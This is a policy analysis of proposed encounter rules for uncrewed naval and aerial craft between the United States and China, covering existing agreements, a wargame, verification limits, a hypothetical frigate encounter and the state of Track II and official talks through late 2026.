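- rule out blinding an uncrewed craft's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or interfering with its control and communication systems
- require uncrewed aircraft to fly in a way that minimises hazards to other aircraft
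- create a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control
- ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed ships, aircraft and underwater vessels
- let either side exempt uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needs.

Neither navy is likely to sign without the last item, even though it would let a government suspend the rules just as a crisis begins. With notice of a suspension, the other side's captains would at least know to expect trouble. A drafter could easily improve the item by requiring the notice to reach the other navy some hours before the suspension takes effect.

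### The CNAS–Hoover exercise

CNAS tried out a draft of the proposals at a workshop in Washington, shortly after the Pentagon announced in 2023 that it planned to field thousands of autonomous systems. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that had given the project $100,000, lists the participants as current and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and AI specialists, some from leading companies. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran the exercise.

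The scenario was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States had sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area, and war looked close. The organisers divided the players into groups and asked each one how the crisis might unfold with different confidence-building measures already in place.

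According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused them, or accepted and then ignored them. The exercise also suggested that the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis. Shugart explains that both governments might then set the rules aside to use uncrewed craft as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to push back without risking lives.

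The second result deserves more weight because it went against the interest of the people who designed the measures. The advice to go ahead without China is an expert judgement that the exercise could not test, since it depends on how Chinese commanders would respond and none are listed among the participants. The groups also had different members as well as different measures, so a calmer outcome in one could reflect better rules or more cautious players. It would take many repetitions with randomly assigned players to tell which. The scenario also started on the edge of war, whereas Shugart expects his rules to help mainly in ordinary times, by preventing such a crisis.

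### What another ship can check

Horowitz and Scharre saw an advantage in rules about conduct, because anyone nearby can see whether another navy's boat kept its distance, even though they can't inspect its code. Shugart built on this in the CNAS report by listing what an outsider can and cannot verify.

Outsiders can observe a craft's position, speed and altitude, its lights and markings, how it normally behaves around others, and whatever it broadcasts. A ship's crew can compare a broadcast position with their own radar. Outsiders can also see whether some craft carry weapons. They cannot readily tell whether a person or a program is steering, what the craft will do if somebody shoots at it or comes very close, which state operates it, or whether a company is operating it for a state. It is also hard to establish whether a craft carries a nuclear weapon, and how many craft are in an area,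 since many are small and some are built to avoid detection. No one can know in advance how a government will react to losing a craft.

Shugart advises drafters to include only rules they can verify, but some of his own provisions don't meet that standard. He lists the nuclear ban, the only provision that neither side could suspend, as unverifiable. The Pentagon's policy of not discussing nuclear weapons aboard particular ships makes compliance even harder to confirm. He doesn't list the ban on jamming as either verifiable or unverifiable. An operator will know that the link has failed, but may struggle to prove that the equipment wasn't faulty or to show who caused the failure.

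Observable conduct is mostly enough to judge a single encounter. If an uncrewed boat cuts across a frigate's bow, it has broken the rule whether the cause was an operator, a program or a broken rudder. The rules only have to make the owner answerable in all three cases. Encounters with uncrewed craft may even be easier to judge, because many record their surroundings and both navies could bring the recordings to their regular safety talks.

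Past conduct is a much poorer guide to the next encounter with uncrewed boats than with crewed ships. Officers get to know how another navy's captains behave, and retraining all those captains takes time, but a navy can change the software on all its uncrewed boats overnight without any visible sign. Even if the software stays the same, after 100 encounters without a breach the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure assumes the next encounter resembles the earlier ones, so a record of routine passings does not give the breach rate for an encounter in which somebody opens fire.

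A navy can see how an uncrewed craft responds to an attack only by provoking it. Shugart writes in a note to the CNAS report that a navy may do this on purpose to learn how the other side has programmed its craft. Checking compliance by observation therefore gives both navies a reason to harass each other's craft, which the rules are meant to discourage. Drafters could weaken that motive by having each side disclose a few basic responses, such as what its craft do when they lose the link to their operators. Those statements might be false, but another ship would discover this the first time it saw a craft lose its link.

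Markings do not reliably show a captain who is responsible for a boat or whether it is armed. Radar will catch a boat that broadcasts a false position but not one that broadcasts a false name. Even a correct name may not settle who is responsible, as the Lightfish encounter off Luzon showed. The Lowy Institute notes that Seasats has some contracts with the US military but seems to have been acting independently of it. Information about a boat's weapons can also go out of date. Baker (2025) points out in *Caught in the Undertow* that many uncrewed vessels have swappable payloads, so a boat that was carrying survey instruments last week may be carrying explosives today. She also expects states to take advantage of how easily they can disguise what they do at sea, and doubts that maritime law alone can consistently deter them.

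### An illustrative encounter

In a hypothetical encounter, a remotely piloted American surface vessel is heading north at 10 knots, and a Chinese frigate is coming straight towards it at 20. When they are 2 nautical miles apart, the frigate's crew jams the vessel's control link. The two are closing at 30 knots, so they will meet in 4 minutes unless one turns or slows.

The vessel's next move depends on its programming. If it stops, the frigate will reach it in 6 minutes. If it turns round and heads home at the same speed, the frigate will need 12 minutes. It may also turn across the frigate's bow. The frigate's captain does not know which to expect, and the American operator can no longer intervene.

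The preamble of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014) refers to "naval vessels and military aircraft", so the captain must first decide whether an uncrewed vessel counts as either. The COLREGs apply either way, and under them two power-driven vessels that meet head-on should each turn to starboard. If the captain turns 30 degrees at once, the frigate will pass nearly 1,300 metres from the American vessel even if that vessel holds its course.

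But the memorandum also calls for early and active communication, and a conscientious captain may spend the time hailing a boat that does not answer. After three minutes of hailing, the same turn would leave about 320 metres between the two vessels, and less given the time a frigate takes to turn. The memorandum does not advise the captain against jamming the link.

Shugart's small amendments would make clear that the memorandum covers the boat, but would change little else here. His fuller rules would forbid the jamming. If the captain obeys, the operator steers to starboard and the encounter ends without incident. If the captain jams the link anyway, or the interference comes from somewhere else, the working frequency is of limited help, because the frigate's call reaches the boat's radio but the operator can hear it only through the failed link. The boat has to answer with an automatic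 message or signal.

The COLREGs already contain something close to Shugart's loss-of-control signal. A vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, and other ships keep out of its way. An uncrewed vessel could do the same, but drafters would have to decide when it should. A boat that has lost contact with its operator but still follows the COLREGs on its own is predictable, while one with a faulty steering program may not be. If both show the same lights, an approaching captain cannot tell whether to expect a turn to starboard. With separate signals for "link lost, following the collision rules" and "keep clear", the captain would know what to expect while there was still time to turn.

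A government could abuse either signal by sending a boat at a warship and blaming a malfunction. Drafters could make the rule more self-enforcing by letting any ship endangered by a boat showing "keep clear" tow it away or disable it. That would need an exception to the memorandum's rule against salvaging the other side's vessels, and a deadline for returning the boat. If Beijing had just exempted uncrewed craft from the agreement, the captain could rely only on the COLREGs, which neither government can suspend by announcement.

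## Whether Washington and Beijing would adopt such rules

American and Chinese experts have been discussing military AI since October 2019 in a Track II dialogue, whose participants do not represent their governments but may brief them. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). If experts from the two countries have worked out encounter rules for uncrewed craft together, they probably did so in this dialogue.

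### What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has published

The dialogue has published no such rules. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants had agreed by early 2024 that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These principles do not cover how a captain should behave near an uncrewed boat.

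The participants have also compiled a glossary. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six terms, including "unmanned systems". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published but did not try to agree on a shared one. This is useful groundwork because much of the trouble with the existing texts comes from definitions, but it doesn't settle whether the 2014 memorandum covers an uncrewed vessel.

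The participants have come closer to the subject in their scenario games, some of which dealt with the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who also ran the CNAS exercise, described the games in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at in-person meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. She said the games also showed where the two sides misread each other. She did not report that the players agreed on any rules of conduct.

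The participants may have gone further in private. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, said at the same event that they published nothing for the first few years so that people could talk without pressure. But someone drafting rules can't cite a private conversation, and on the public record the question of encounters between uncrewed craft is still open.

### Kahl's measures and the Chinese replies

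Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who has led the American delegation, made the most relevant proposals to come out of the dialogue. They appear in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, in his comments on Sisson's framework for thinking about AI-related military crises. Kahl offers them as ideas to explore, and they are his own rather than shared positions of the two delegations.

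He suggests that both governments pledge to keep people in control during routine peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts and the shadowing of ships. A person would have to authorise any use of weapons, including by an AI-enabled craft. This is stricter than the "shoot-second posture" that Horowitz and Scharre described, under which a craft could return fire by itself. A craft that lost its link would have to hold its fire, because nobody could authorise it to shoot. Jammed craft would therefore be safer to be near, but the other navy would have one more reason to jam them.

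The pledge would cover only weapons, so it would not have affected the glider seizure or the Lightfish encounters, where nobody fired. It could supplement rules on distance, interference and salvage, but not replace them.

Kahl also proposes that each side notify the other of peacetime exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what it learned about safety. This would not cover ordinary patrols, where most unplanned encounters happen. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS who replied to Sisson in the same publication, goes further, suggesting advance notice of deployments and reports after operations.

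Kahl also suggests a standard procedure for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has effects its owner did not intend. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests that such a message could include the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of spoofing, and the steps taken to contain it. He wants the two governments to use the channel to establish whether an anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, and to leave blame for later. A message about a runaway boat would also need to include its last known position and course, and whether its operator has regained control.

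Kahl calls the main obstacle a "double-distinguishability problem". AI software with military uses may sit in civilian networks as well as military ones, and even among military platforms, an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. A side that opened its systems enough to prove the difference might expose weaknesses or help the other side's spies. This is a strong argument against writing encounter rules for "AI-enabled" craft only, because each navy could deny that its boat belonged to the category. The problem is much smaller for rules that, like Shugart's, apply to every uncrewed craft regardless of its software.

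Sun and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, were responding to Sisson's framework, and neither goes through Kahl's list item by item. Sun accepts strict human control over target identification in lethal operations, but he would gradually allow some surveillance and logistics systems to run without constant human control, provided people can trace afterwards what the systems did. Surveillance craft are the most likely to meet a foreign warship, so under his approach the rules would depend heavily on good records and predictable programming. He also warns that "human control" may be a formality, with a person approving whatever the machine proposes. He names contested maritime zones as a suitable case for preventive measures and joint exercises, which is an encouraging sign that Chinese experts might take an interest in encounter rules.

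Xiao is more doubtful that such rules should come first. She describes the two countries as caught in a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and she writes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward". She would begin with areas of low sensitivity, such as AI safety principles and best practices, which do not include the conduct of warships in the South China Sea. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, said instead that the dialogue rests on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues. The history of INCSEA supports Edelman's view, since Washington and Moscow signed it as adversaries.

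It is hard to tell whether the governments listen to the dialogue. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the participants had already agreed on. Kahl said they were proud of this, though the presidents might have reached the same position without them. The promise was also easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. By contrast, rules for uncrewed craft would constrain what the two navies do every week.

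### What Beijing wants

The idea of encounter rules has some support in China as well as in the United States. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for measures modelled on INCSEA. He did not speak for the government, whose official statements on military AI are much more general. According to Qi's summary of them, the government wants states, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently, keep it under human control and avoid an arms race. Beijing wants governments to negotiate rules on military AI under the United Nations. These principles are compatible with a bilateral code for uncrewed craft but do not commit China to one.

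Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says China prefers to build trust before accepting verification. American negotiators tend to expect verification to produce trust. This difference has blocked or delayed more ambitious arms control, but it should matter less for rules of conduct, because each navy can observe whether the other complies. It would matter more for rules that require disclosure, such as telling the other navy what a craft does when it loses its communications link.

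Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert who took part in the games, said at the event reported by Brookings that states had spent a great deal of time on norms for cyberspace. These were hard to verify, he said, so governments ended up accusing each other of breaking them. A ban on jamming could easily lead to the same accusations, while a minimum passing distance probably would not.

China's deepest objection is to where American forces operate. Beijing regards American surveillance near its coast as a threat, while Washington insists on its right to carry it out. In Beijing's view, rules that make close encounters safer also make it easier for the United States to continue activities that China wants to stop. Uncrewed craft now do more of the surveillance, so extending the rules to them strengthens the objection, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask why Beijing should promise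 not to interfere with these craft.

China might accept such rules because it has its own growing fleet to protect, including gliders and drones that work in waters where other countries do not want them. A ban on seizing or blinding uncrewed craft would bind American captains too. How much this appeals to Beijing depends on whether it expects to operate mostly near its own coast, where it does the intercepting, or increasingly far away.

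### What Washington has committed itself to

American policy on autonomous weapons is more detailed than China's, but it has no encounter rules either. Qi cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Certain autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so Kahl's pledge would go further than current American policy. Because the directive governs weapons, it would also be of little help to the designer of an unarmed survey boat who has to decide how closely it may pass a Chinese frigate.

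In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which asks governments to follow international law and build in safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. China did not endorse it. Qi nevertheless finds the two countries' principles compatible in spirit, and as written, they are. The two countries disagree largely about who should write the rules, since Washington gathered a group of willing states while Beijing prefers the UN.

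Both governments declined to join an international declaration on responsible military AI in 2026. This is a bad sign for agreement on general principles, but a weaker one for agreement on encounter rules. A broad declaration covers all of a government's military AI, including weapons it has not built yet, whereas a code for encounters covers only how captains should act, and how uncrewed vessels should be programmed to act, when they meet the other navy. The two governments have already signed agreements of that narrower kind with each other.

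### Whether INCSEA suits this pair of countries

The American naval lawyer Raul Pedrozo, who condemned the seizure of the glider, has also argued against an INCSEA agreement with China. In his view, the Soviet Union had an ocean-going navy and, like the United States, wanted to sail and fly wherever the law of the sea allowed, so both sides gained from making encounters safe. China, by contrast, disputes the right of American forces to operate in much of the area where encounters happen. Other critics add that China may find the risk of collision useful, because American commanders who worry about it may send fewer missions. An agreement that removed this worry would also remove a reason for them to hold back.

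Pedrozo's point about the Soviet navy is somewhat weaker now. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships and regularly sends them into the open Pacific, so it has more reason than before to want predictable behaviour from others. The dispute over surveillance near its coast is as wide as ever, but Beijing still signed the 2014 memorandum and the 2015 supplement, both of which borrow heavily from INCSEA. Pedrozo's argument therefore does not establish that China will never sign such rules, and it is more useful to ask whether China follows the rules it signs.

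China's record of following existing rules for military encounters is poor in places. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade. The count comes from one side, and the Pentagon decides what is risky, but an increase that large is unlikely to be just a product of how it counts. The Pentagon later reported a marked fall after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The same rules were in force before and after the meeting, so the most likely explanation is that Chinese pilots were doing roughly what their superiors wanted throughout. This supports the critics who think Beijing uses risk deliberately.

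It also shows that China can reduce the risk when it chooses. Agreed rules are useful at such times, because pilots and captains ordered to be careful still need to know what counts as careful. This applies even more to uncrewed craft, since a government can't simply program its drones to be more careful after a summit if nobody has defined what that means.

The US-China talks are more fragile than those under INCSEA. China suspended the maritime talks under the MMCA in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until 2024. That November, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes this as the first such breakdown in a year. If new rules relied on an annual meeting to settle disputes over uncrewed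 craft, that meeting would sometimes not take place.

All this favours small technical amendments over a new treaty. Both governments could accept a sentence stating that "naval vessels" and "military aircraft" include uncrewed ones without changing their views of surveillance near China's coast. Naval officers could draft it, and it would remain in place if talks were suspended. Britain and Russia made a change of this kind in 2021, when relations between them were bad. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, draws a similar lesson from the MMCA, finding that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in it.

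An amendment would not restrain a government that wants a dangerous encounter, and it could give China a new grievance if American drones kept flying near its coast under rules that explicitly protected them. But without one, a captain who wants to behave properly has to guess whether the existing rules cover uncrewed platforms.

### The official talks in 2026

The two governments have talked about AI and about military safety more in 2026 than for several years, mostly in separate meetings. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Ryan Hass of Brookings called an earlier attempt, held in Geneva in May 2024 under President Biden, "shambolic" and said that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

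Uncrewed craft do not seem near the top of the new agenda. Hass thought the most pressing subject was AI-enabled cyberattacks and the threat to critical infrastructure, and Edelman added biological weapons. Tsinghua CISS recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors. Sun, writing in the June 2026 collection, advises the two governments to build on the principles they already share instead of "rushing into substantive military dialogues". If his advice reflects official thinking, a proposal on uncrewed vessels would do better in the existing maritime talks, where officers discuss how ships and aircraft should behave, than in the AI dialogue.

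Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. It is unclear whether faulty software on a navy boat would count as an AI-related incident. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

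The two militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum on preventing military incidents by early December. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly, and agreed that practical measures were important. On 15 November a Russian news report, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), cited the South China Morning Post as reporting that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the negotiations, so this time the delay may be coming from Washington.

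Even a signed memorandum would help with only part of the problem. The frigate's captain in the hypothetical encounter had four minutes, and the two defence ministries are unlikely to connect a call and get word to the bridge in that time. A working channel would be most useful afterwards, when one government wants to explain that its boat malfunctioned and the other has to decide whether to believe it.

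Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so its terms are known only from his description.

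Those terms are loose. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying "SI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that this is short for "super intelligence", the term the two leaders had chosen in September to replace "artificial intelligence". If "SI" is only a new name for AI, the understanding could cover an autonomous patrol boat, but if it means exceptionally capable systems, the boat's navigation program falls outside it. "Involved" is also unclear, since an officer who approved the boat's instructions three weeks earlier was arguably involved in everything it did afterwards. Still, a drafter could use the understanding as political cover for Kahl's narrower pledge on weapons.

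The maritime talks under the MMCA took place in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that at both meetings officers reviewed how the two sides had carried out the existing encounter rules and discussed ways to improve maritime safety. The newspaper also quoted Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, as saying that the two militaries need to refine the rules regularly. He is not an official, but a state newspaper printed his remark on the day the Shanghai meeting ended.

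No public readout of the maritime talks or of the November working group appears to mention uncrewed craft. The readouts are only a few sentences long and name few specific subjects, so uncrewed craft may still have come up. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) says the officers in Shanghai exchanged ideas on topics for the 2027 working group, and Global Times says they agreed on the topics. Neither outlet has published the list.
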